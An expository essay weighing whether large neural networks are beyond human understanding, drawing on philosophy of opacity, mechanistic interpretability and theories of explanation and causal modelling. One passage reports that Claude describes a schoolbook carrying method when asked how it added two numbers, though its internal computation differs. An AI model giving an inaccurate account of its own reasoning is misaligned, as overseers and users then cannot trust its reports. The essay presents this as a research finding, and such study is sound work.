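# Are complex AI models beyond human understanding, or only represented in a form that resists symbolic causal reasoning?

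## What is known about a neural network and what is not understood

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the constants in it by adjusting them until the outputs are good. Such networks predict the shapes of proteins and play Go better than any person, and the language models behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude contain billions of constants. An engineer with a copy of such a model can read every constant, record every intermediate number and repeat any run exactly, but nobody can explain in useful terms how a large model reaches most of its answers.

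Anthropic's researchers, who build these models, write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), "We don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. It is also odd because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can observe a network exactly and run "perfectly reproducible" experiments, while other scientists struggle with imprecise instruments. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move any atom at will. Such a physicist could still be unable to explain the system that the atoms make up.

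A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because of software outside the network. The network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the same text always produces the same probabilities. Other software then picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the whole arrangement a system and distinguish it from the network inside it. They also warn that a full account of the network might not explain a system that uses tools or joins several models together. But the puzzle already arises for the network alone.

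### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds up the products, adds another constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a simple non-linear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. Perhaps the most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With a ReLU, this unit outputs 0.87.

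That output is the unit's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights are fixed after training. (The word "weights" usually includes the biases, since training sets both.) Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes how software splits the user's words into tokens and converts these to numbers, which pass through a language model's layers until the last one produces the next token. Large language models add further operations to the plain units described here, but those are also arithmetic that anyone with the weights can carry out.

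Training sets the weights by trial and correction. The procedure runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. For a language model, the desired output is the token that came next in some text. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The procedure repeats these steps on more examples a very large number of times.

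The procedure for training a neural network is well understood. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, observe that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program backpropagation themselves. But training can settle on any weights that lower the loss, and it leaves no record of the method those weights carry out. Duede and Davey grant that the trained network is transparent in a "numerically trivial sense", because people can read its weights, but they deny that people can generally use the weights to work out the rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs.

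Duede and Davey's main example suggests that the length of a neural network's computation is not what makes it hard to understand. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by computer that four colours suffice for any map. Their program checked 1,834 basic maps, ran for over a month, and produced a proof too long for any mathematician to go through step by step. Even so, Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which map the program was checking and how far it had got, because it did what they would have done by hand. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise four-colourable maps and has never made a mistake. An observer could see which map was in the input but could not say how the network was evaluating it.

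Duede (2022) writes in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that people can inspect a neural network's mathematics but generally cannot interpret it to see how the parts contribute to the result. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque, a term Paul Humphreys defined by whether a person knows the elements of the process that matter.

### One computation in two forms

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the difference between having the numbers and understanding them easier to see. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has two units in a middle layer, with activations h1 and h2, and a single output:

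h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

Four inputs are possible, and the arithmetic for each takes one line.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

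Jurafsky and Martin use this network, which they take from an earlier textbook, except that theirs also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes none of the four results. They chose the weights by hand, whereas a real network would have learned them. Nine constants specify the network completely: four 1s for the connections into the middle layer, 0 and −1 for the biases there, 1 and −2 for the connections to the output, and 0 for the final bias. Someone who had only that list would know this network as thoroughly as engineers know Claude. The same function can also be described in words: the output is 1 when exactly one input is on.

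The four possible inputs form the corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two corners where the output should be 1 from the two where it should be 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest type therefore cannot compute the function. The middle layer solves this problem by producing the same pair of activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), after which a straight line can separate the cases. Jurafsky and Martin describe the middle layer as a new representation of the input.

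How the network computes its output can also be described in words. The activation h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only when both are on, and the output is the count, minus two if both are on. Someone with this account can answer new questions without going back to the table. For example, if both inputs are on and an experimenter holds h2 at 0, nothing is subtracted from the count, so the output is 2. Setting a variable or an activation to a chosen value to see what changes downstream is called an intervention.

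"Exactly one input is on" does not tell us how the network computes its output, because other networks compute the same function by other means. One of them is max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1). Its middle units detect "x1 on, x2 off" and "x2 on, x1 off", and neither counts anything. The two networks agree on all four inputs in the table, but when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

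They also borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who analysed information-processing machines at three levels: the task and the logic of the strategy for it, the algorithm and its representations, and the physical implementation. Researchers can describe the counting network at all three levels. For a large model, they can describe nearly everything about the implementation but only fragments of the other two levels.

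Researchers understand parts of some computations in detail. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the network computes roughly how large the sum is, another computes its last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, so its account of its own workings is unreliable. When Anthropic described this kind of tracing in March 2025, it captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Amodei reports that researchers had found over 30 million features (properties of the input that a network represents internally) in the mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

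### What "beyond human understanding" can mean

People who call large models beyond human understanding may be claiming any of several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The mildest claim is that nobody understands the models yet. Anthropic and Amodei claim only this, and both describe research meant to change it. Computer Weekly quotes this year's International AI Safety Report as saying that how and why general-purpose models behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". That is a claim about prediction, which differs from understanding because a person might predict a model's behaviour well from its track record without knowing anything about its mechanism.

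A bolder claim is that people cannot understand large models in the terms now used to describe them, such as "weight" and "unit", but might understand them in other terms. Amodei's history of the field gives this idea some support. When Anthropic's researchers examined single units in language models, a few matched a recognisable word or concept, but the great majority were "an incoherent pastiche". The researchers then used a technique from signal processing to find combinations of units that matched much clearer concepts, so single units seem often to have been the wrong thing to study. Some of the missing terms might not be technical, since a model might rely on distinctions that no human language has a word for yet.

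The strongest claim is that no human could understand certain models in any terms, however long they tried. This would imply the weaker claims, but does not follow from them. Years of failure to make sense of single units would be expected if networks were beyond human understanding, but also if researchers had been describing them badly.

### The limit view and the representation view

According to the limit view, humans cannot understand some models, however their workings are represented. According to the representation view, models are hard to understand because of how their workings are represented, and a better representation would remove the difficulty. The two views contradict each other if the representation view is meant to cover every model.

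The form is usually symbolic and causal. A symbol is a discrete item that has a stable meaning and combines with other symbols by rules. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each changes when others are set to new values. The account of the counting network is symbolic because it uses the symbols "on", "off" and "both", and it is causal because it correctly predicts what happens when someone holds h2 at zero.

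Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is close to the representation view. Its strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", a notion they leave to be defined in later work. The weak version claims this only for most of what is important. They offer no argument for either version and present the principle as a conjecture on which their field depends. They assume that the human has sufficient time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Two people who make different assumptions about such help may seem to disagree about human limits, for example when one is thinking of a single reader with little time and the other of a research community with computers.

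The weak version is compatible with the limit view. People might understand most of a model and still find that its computation uses what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an alien concept, which no translation could make intelligible to humans. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causal steps by which trained networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think these researchers should consider changing direction if even the weak version turns out to be false.

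Few researchers state either view in its pure form, though some clearly lean to one side. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports an October 2024 talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubted that anyone would ever be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He thought the obstacles were fundamental, though researchers might find interesting clues. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. His prediction is compatible with some version of the limit view, because people could diagnose many problems in a model without fully understanding it, just as a doctor can diagnose many problems from a scan without understanding the whole body.

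If the limit view is right about a model, new methods will explain part of its behaviour, but progress will then stop. Any explanation short enough to follow will fail on some inputs that matter, and correcting it will make it too long to follow. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have suggested a possible reason, which is that a trained network may have no compact description even though its training procedure does. Researchers would then do better to check what models produce, or to pursue Bengio's hope of an AI that reaches its answers by a process that breaks down into interpretable parts.

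If the representation view is right, the unexplained share of a model's behaviour should shrink as researchers find better ways to represent the model. People who learn such a representation should also be able to predict how the model will respond to inputs and interventions that nobody has tried. The view is hard to refute by experience because it does not imply that this will happen soon, and a failed search may only mean that a suitable representation is very hard to find. The limit view is easier to refute for a particular large model, since one account of that model that people could follow and that held up under intervention would be enough. To establish the limit view, its defenders need an argument that covers representations nobody has tried.

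## Epistemic opacity and when it is a permanent limit

Some ignorance about neural networks may end when researchers find better methods. The limit view requires a kind of ignorance that no method could end, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual definition of it before deep learning became common. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was writing about computer simulations, whose results scientists rely on although nobody can check every calculation behind them. He gave two definitions:

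- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

Opacity in this sense is always relative to someone. A refrigerator is opaque to most of its owners, who do not know how it works, and transparent to an engineer who does. Plain opacity is also relative to a time, so a proof that is opaque to a student in September may be transparent to her by June. Essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same, so only essential opacity would support the limit view.

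Both definitions depend on X knowing *all* the relevant elements. A proof is therefore opaque to a mathematician who knows every relevant step except one, just as it is to someone who has never seen it. Similarly, on Humphreys's wording, a process could be essentially opaque to people who know nearly everything about it. Humphreys remarks that readers could define partial and full opacity for themselves. According to Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Beisbart (2021) treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a process is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

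A process can be essentially opaque even if people can know any one of its elements. A visitor to a large library can read any book in it but cannot read them all. Similarly, an engineer can look up any weight in a language model, but the model may still be essentially opaque to her if every weight is relevant.

### Which elements are relevant

Humphreys writes only that relevance depends on the kind of process. Mathematicians, for example, may disagree about whether a step in a proof is part of its justification or too trivial to include. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) develops this idea by defining an element as something like a step in the process that turns inputs into outputs. He counts an element as relevant if the agent knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the output. Taken literally, this definition would make opacity impossible, because the agent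 would already know every relevant element. Zednik presumably means elements that the agent could cite if it knew them.

Different people need to know different things about the same model. Zednik gives the example of a bank that uses a trained model to estimate the risk of lending to an applicant. A teller needs to know what to enter for income, date of birth and address, and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the model needs to know which internal variables link its inputs to its outputs. Zednik thinks explanations in terms of hardware, mathematics or reasons can all be legitimate, though not all will be useful to the same person.

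As a result, the model may be transparent to a teller who has no idea how it estimates risk, and anyone could remove opacity by asking an easier question. People who claim that a model is beyond human understanding must therefore specify what they want to understand. The limit view and the representation view disagree about how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs, and the teller's knowledge does not help answer that question.

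Even for that question, the weights may be the wrong elements. Zednik points out that many deep networks form high-level representations that do not correspond neatly to individual weights, and that knowing these representations is arguably more useful for explaining what the network does. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in a computer's record of every molecule in a glass of water. Someone trying to explain the turbulence needs information other than the position of one more molecule.

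### What "given the nature of X" allows

What people can know, given their nature, depends on what help they may use. Someone who read one weight per second without a break would need almost 32 years to read a billion weights, and would forget most of them long before the end. A thousand people could share the reading and finish in under twelve days, but each would have read only a thousandth of the weights. A person with a computer could search the weights and run experiments on them without reading them.

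Humphreys writes that "no human or group of humans can in practice" reproduce or understand most simulations. He insists on the words "in practice". When another philosopher claimed that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers, Humphreys called this a "philosophical fantasy".

Zednik reads the impossibility in Humphreys's definition as practical rather than logical. It depends on limited time, money and computing power, so techniques that use these resources better can make more things possible, even if some systems stay opaque. Greif similarly holds that opacity is essential only to the extent that an agent has no realistic way to overcome the constraints in a given situation.

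On the practical reading, essential opacity can end. Humphreys thinks that if mathematicians found a way to solve a simulation's equations directly, without computing a long series of approximations, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. Scientists mostly want to understand the behaviour that the simulation produces, and they would no longer need its millions of steps for that, even if the new solution replaced the simulation and left those steps as hard to follow as before.

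If "impossible" instead means impossible with any tools and in any representation, essential opacity is permanent by definition, but much harder to establish. A computation may be too large for people to know one step at a time, yet they might still be able to know it in some other way.

### Three levels of transparency

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data, and an astronomer who understood the algorithm and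 the code perfectly could still miss the error.

Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem was also too long for a person to check, but their program differs from a large trained network at two of Creel's levels of transparency.

| Level | Appel and Haken's program | A large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Its authors know the algorithm, which checks each map as they would | Researchers know the training algorithm but only fragments of what the network has learned to do |
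| Structural | Its authors can explain how the code does the checking | Researchers know each unit's arithmetic but not what most units contribute |
| Run | The computer ran for over a month, and nobody could follow every step | Engineers can record every activation but cannot read them all |

Creel considers an observer who has a network's weights and a new image. If the network is small enough, the observer could trace each unit's response and so predict how the network will classify the image. But the observer would still not know why the network classifies it correctly, how much each unit contributes, or why another network might classify images differently.

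Her example counts against the view, from an earlier book by Humphreys, that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that speed doesn't matter, since programmers can study the record of a run after it has finished. The number of steps does matter, because examining them all could take longer than a lifetime. But a person who had examined every step might still not understand how they work together to produce the result, so Creel treats these as two separate kinds of transparency.

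Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, uses Creel's levels to reach a stronger conclusion, that it is impossible to identify the high-level rules by which deep learning models turn inputs into outputs. This is false for neural networks in general, because the small counting network's rule fits in one sentence. For large models, the claim goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's researchers recovered part of Claude's method for adding two numbers, so at least some of a large model's rules can be discovered.

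### Representational opacity

Humphreys later described representational opacity, a form of opacity specific to trained networks. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) used the term in the title of *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, and Humphreys returned to it in 2021. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys regarded the representations in deep networks as implicit and distributed. A representation is implicit if people must make inferences or apply transformations to find out what it refers to. Humphreys added that, for deep networks, the methods for making these inferences are often "unknown". A representation is distributed if many units together represent one feature and each unit helps represent many features.

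A small change to the counting network illustrates both properties. The network's middle layer held h1, the number of inputs that are on, and h2, which is 1 only when both are on. Suppose a programmer replaces these with two mixtures, a = h1 + h2 and b = h1 + 2 × h2, and changes the output to 4a − 3b. The network still gives the same result for each of the four input combinations. Both a and b are 0 when neither input is on and 1 when only one is on. When both inputs are on, a is 3 and b is 4.

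The formula 2a − b gives the count of the inputs, and b − a gives a simple signal for "both on", but neither a nor b is itself the count or the signal. A person who did not know these formulas could study a and b for a long time without understanding the network. Once the person learns them, the network makes sense, although nothing in it has changed.

In this example the opacity came only from the lack of a method. Humphreys's word "unknown" also describes what is known at a particular time, so representational opacity, as he defines it, is a case of plain opacity. It would be essential opacity only if no suitable method existed, if nobody could ever find or use one, or if people could not grasp what it revealed. Humphreys took the last possibility seriously. He and Alvarado asked whether some representations that match no familiar linguistic concept are "permanently unknowable", and in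 2020 he wrote that networks may represent aspects of reality that humans are perhaps unable to interpret. He did not show that any actual network does so.

Ratti argues that Humphreys was too pessimistic about how opacity affects science. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot use a large trained model to explain how the parts of a cell interact to produce a tumour, but they can still use it to sort tumours into molecular types and compare the results with clinical and laboratory measures. Physicists have worked in a similar way for decades. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), they used some Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by repeated random sampling, even though these were inscrutable in practice.

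But people can use and test something they do not understand, so this reply does not refute the limit view. Ratti even supports that view in one respect, calling the translation of such models into biological mechanisms an "impossible task". He argues that models perform better with more features, while biologists find it harder to grasp how the parts of a mechanism fit together as the number of parts grows. That is a good reason to expect translation to fail if each part of the model has to correspond to a part of the explanation, but a weaker one if researchers can first find a description of the model with fewer parts.

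### The argument from unsurveyability

Mathematicians call a proof surveyable if a person can go through it and check each step. Many people's sense that large models are beyond understanding seems to rest on the thought that their computations are unsurveyable. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A large model produces an answer through billions of steps.
2. No human could follow billions of steps.
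3. Every step is an epistemically relevant element of the process.
4. So the process is essentially opaque to humans.
5. Humans cannot understand a process that is essentially opaque to them.
6. So humans cannot understand how the model produces its answers.

Almost nobody would dispute the claims about the number of steps and human stamina. It is harder to defend both the claim that every step is relevant and the claim that essential opacity rules out understanding. If "relevant" covers every multiplication, the process is essentially opaque to an unaided reader, but people may be able to understand it without knowing every multiplication. If "relevant" covers only what people need for understanding, essential opacity does rule out understanding, but the number of multiplications no longer shows that the process is essentially opaque.

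In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that, because nobody could survey Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, mathematicians knew the theorem only through a kind of experiment. They had to assume that carefully written programs reliably produce true results, which is an assumption about the world, not about mathematics. Tyler Burge disagreed and compared the computer to a mathematician's memory. Someone who remembers proving a lemma may rely on it without first testing their memory. Duede and Davey side with Burge, because the program carried out Appel and Haken's own reasoning.

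Tymoczko and Burge disagreed about how mathematicians know that the theorem is true, but the case against the unsurveyability argument does not depend on who was right. Appel and Haken understood how their program worked without following its month of calculation, so people can understand a process that they cannot survey. (They might still have lacked an illuminating reason why four colours are enough, but that concerns the theorem and not the program.)

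The same is true of much simpler programs. A program that adds the whole numbers from one to a billion performs about a billion additions, but a beginner can understand it from a few lines of code. A person who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out the total without running it.

A defender of the argument can answer that these programs repeat a few rules many times, whereas a language model contains billions of different weights, so its description is as unsurveyable as its computation. This reply is fair for the adding program and, to a lesser extent, for Appel and Haken's. Long ordinary programs are a better comparison, because their code can also be too long for one person to read. Creel explains that programmers cope by dividing the code into functions. Each function does one job, such as multiplying matrices, and guarantees a certain type of output for a correct input. A programmer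 who knows what a function does can usually ignore how it works, and a map of the functions shows how they fit together.

Programmers build climate models over many years by joining smaller models of things such as oceans, ice and clouds, and they add local repairs, known as kludges, that have no basis in theory. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg concluded that, for some climate models, no method could show how much each smaller model contributes to the success of the whole. Widely used programs can also contain hidden errors. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared two standard cosmology packages, they found coding errors that nobody in their field had known about.

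All these programs get harder to understand as they get longer, but people manage much better when the parts have separate jobs. No programmer gave the parts of a trained network separate jobs. Creel doubts that a map of the network's units would help, since the units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. In the worst case, an idea Humphreys drew from David Marr, many processes act at once and their interaction "is its own simplest description". If a language model were like that throughout, people would have nothing shorter to learn than the computation itself.

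The view that opacity is a permanent limit must therefore rest on a claim about the structure of networks, not on how quickly people read. The evidence on structure is mixed so far. Most single units in language models don't match a recognisable concept, but the two paths Claude uses to add numbers perform separate functions.

Burge also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Other people might trust the genius because of a good track record, but they would not share the genius's reasons. Duede and Davey think a trained network is in the same position. They propose attaching a transparent program that checks the proofs an opaque network produces. Mathematicians could then know that a theorem is true even if its proof is too long to read, but they would not understand the network any better.

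### A fact of nature or a matter of cost

An opaque process may be one that people cannot survey, or one that nobody finds worth surveying. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines "Humphreys opacity" as a decision-maker's inability to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. Schliesser writes that this inability might be an effect of physical reality or merely the result of weighing costs against benefits, but he sets the question aside.

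His definition is broader than Humphreys's because it includes a condition about time. If investigators need a month to reconstruct a decision, the process is opaque to an executive who must act today, even if the investigators eventually understand it fully. This kind of opacity is common in large organisations and has nothing to do with the limits of the human mind. Schliesser doubts, however, that extra time would always be enough for language models. He compares them with aircraft, which carry recorders so that engineers can trace a crash to its causes. He says language models have no equivalent and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

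Engineers can record everything that happens inside a network, but they don't know what each part is for. Aircraft engineers do know this about an aircraft, so they can use a sensor reading as a clue. D. S. Battistoli, a reader of Schliesser's post, commented that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy made a decision, but that as far as anyone knows no auditor could ever do this for a language model. Schliesser replied that he did not want to rule out future developments making the internal steps easier to audit.

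Some of the present difficulty is the amount of labor required. In 2025, people needed hours to interpret Anthropic's traces of even a short prompt. At three hours each, a million prompts would take one person about 1,500 working years, but 1,500 people could finish in a year, and software that did part of the work would reduce the labor further. Hiring more people would not be enough, because the traces were incomplete and anyone using the same method would miss the same things. A better method might recover what is missing. The limit would be permanent only if, for some reason, every faithful explanation of the model had to be too long for people to follow, too hard for them to find, or in terms they could not learn.

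## What counts as understanding, and whether it must be symbolic and causal

An explanation of a network may be too long to follow, or use terms that people cannot learn, depending on what they must be able to do with it. Philosophers disagree about what people must be able to do, so an engineer may understand a network by one philosopher's standard but not another's.

Most of them agree that feeling sure is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes psychological research in which people thought they knew how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals move a bicycle, but were often badly wrong. Claude's false account of carrying the 1 could give a reader the same confidence. Knowing a cause may not be enough either. Bradford Skow imagines someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, but not how acid turns it red. He thinks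 this person does not yet understand why it did. Others find this too strict, since people seem to understand why chopping onions makes their eyes water even if they know no chemistry.

### Explanation, use and compression

On the simplest account, people understand why something happened if they know a correct explanation of it. Khalifa's *EMU Defended* argues that philosophers who have a theory of how people come to know explanations need no separate theory of understanding. Knowing an explanation takes more than a lucky guess, but Khalifa thinks it takes no special ability beyond what scientists ordinarily do, which is to test rival explanations and keep the ones with the best support. By his standard, researchers would understand why a network gave an answer once they had found the correct explanation and tested it against the alternatives.

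According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens thinks of a correct explanation as a deductive argument whose steps mirror the causal process that produced the result. He thinks it should also show which factors made a difference. The usual explanation of why a gas takes up less room under higher pressure treats the forces between distant molecules as zero. Strevens thinks this falsehood is helpful because it shows that those forces do not matter here.

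For a network, Strevens's account would require deriving the output in steps that each correspond to something that happens in the network. The derivation could leave out any weight that could be different without changing the output. If most of Claude's weights make no difference to its answer to a particular sum, a correct explanation of that answer might be short.

According to Henk de Regt, quoted in Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), people understand a phenomenon only if their explanation of it rests on a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to people who can draw conclusions from it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist can tell that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside without calculating by how much.

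Alison Hills also defines understanding partly by abilities, and Beisbart lists the six she requires. Someone who understands why something happened can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the cause to the result and from the result back to the cause, both in the actual case and in similar ones. These abilities would be a good test of whether someone understands a network. A person who understood how Claude adds 36 and 59 could predict that the answer would probably still be close to 95 if the path for the last digit failed. If Claude answered 93, she could suggest which path had failed.

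Suppose software produced a correct 10,000-page explanation of one of Claude's answers, and an engineer checked every page. She may understand the answer by Khalifa's standard, because she knows a correct explanation of it. De Regt's standard requires that she be able to say roughly what would happen in a slightly different case without going back to the pages.

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) defines one person as understanding a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Wilkenfeld's example comes from teaching logic. Just before an exam, his students may be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he could not, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules he remembers. A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof for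 speed, and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step in the middle.

Wilkenfeld measures compression using minimum description length, a method borrowed from statistics. It adds the length of a general rule to the length of any other information needed to recover the data. For a string of a million alternating 0s and 1s, the rule "alternate, starting with 0" is enough. If three digits break the pattern, the description must also give their positions, but it is still very short. If half the digits break the pattern in no particular order, the list of exceptions is about as long as the string, so using the rule doesn't shorten the description.

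A description of a network could fail in the same way. Researchers might find a simple rule that covers most of a model's behaviour, with a list of exceptions too long for anyone to learn. (Whether this must happen for capable models is a question about which there are proofs.)

Software can shrink a file of weights without helping anyone understand it, so not every compression counts as understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition concerns people, who must be able to rebuild the information themselves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws on his work when it describes good explanations of networks as compressing observations by exploiting regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise think of explanations in terms of how much they compress and how well they convey an understanding that generalises to new cases.

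Wilkenfeld's definition only compares how well people understand something, and it sets no threshold for understanding. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she has some understanding of why, and his wife, who has sat through such meetings, has more. On this account, an engineer who can predict a few effects of a few interventions on a model already understands it a little, so nobody could show that a model is beyond human understanding without saying how much understanding the situation requires.

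### Understanding a model and understanding the world with it

Philosophers developed these accounts mainly to describe how scientists understand nature, and a scientist may care about a network only as a means to that understanding. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that such a scientist does not need the network to be simple or transparent.

One of her examples is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. They used it to predict 78 medical problems in 76,214 patients, and it raised accuracy by 15%. It did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

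Sullivan compares Deep Patient with a much simpler model, which the economist Thomas Schelling used to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though the rule didn't move coins merely for being in a local minority.

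Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, but not that real segregation arose that way. Researchers tested this against real populations only many years later. Knowing more about the model's internal details, such as the route of a particular coin or the programming language of a computer version, would not have helped. Schelling lacked evidence connecting his model to actual cities. Sullivan calls this lack "link uncertainty" and thinks that it, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world with neural networks.

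She supports this with the example of a climate model that has to compute factorials (5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Programmers can write this computation in at least two ways, and a climate scientist need not know which one the program uses.

Räz and Beisbart reply that the factorial is a poor analogy for a trained network. A scientist who does not know how a program computes factorials still knows what a factorial is, and a short formula gives the right output for any input. No such formula picks out the black-and-white images that show a handwritten 7. Even at 28 by 28 pixels there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them. So the scientist knows neither the function she wants nor, in any useful form, the one the network computes.

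Sullivan thinks scientists know enough about a network from how they trained and tested it, and from tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map can show, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Räz and Beisbart object that each map describes the network's behaviour only for one image and others very similar to it. Some popular methods also produce similar maps after researchers scramble the network's weights, so their maps are weak evidence of what the network learned.

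A network's success in testing is hard to explain. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a 2017 experiment in which networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, which shows that they can memorise their training examples. The same kind of network does well on new images when the labels are real, and researchers still lack a full theory of why it learns the pattern in the data instead of only memorising the examples.

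Sullivan's argument works best for questions about what is possible. Deep Patient shows that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia, and nobody has to look inside the network to learn this. Her critics have the better case on why people develop schizophrenia. Researchers have to know what the network relies on to tell whether it is using real causes or a quirk of how hospitals keep records, so here link uncertainty and opacity are partly the same problem. Beisbart reaches a compromise in a later paper, arguing that a network rarely gives scientists an explanation by itself, because they typically do not know whether it contains one, but that they can use it to gather information for an explanation of their own.

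Neither position settles whether people can understand the networks themselves. Sullivan accepts that opacity can prevent people from understanding how a model works, so someone who holds the limit view could agree with everything she says about medicine.

### Causes on a wet pavement

A causal model has a precise definition. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the standard one, in which every variable V has an equation of the form

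V = f(parents of V, U).

The parents are the variables that affect V directly, and U stands for everything outside the model that affects V. A full model also includes probabilities for the outside factors. People often draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects.

A common example has a season, rain, a sprinkler and a pavement. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, which its owner uses more in dry months. Either rain or the sprinkler is enough to wet the pavement, so wet = max(rain, sprinkler), where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". Suppose that within each season the sprinkler ran independently of the rain, and that 200 days went as follows.

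| Season | Days | Days with rain | Days with sprinkler on | Days with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Rainy | 100 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 100 | 20 |

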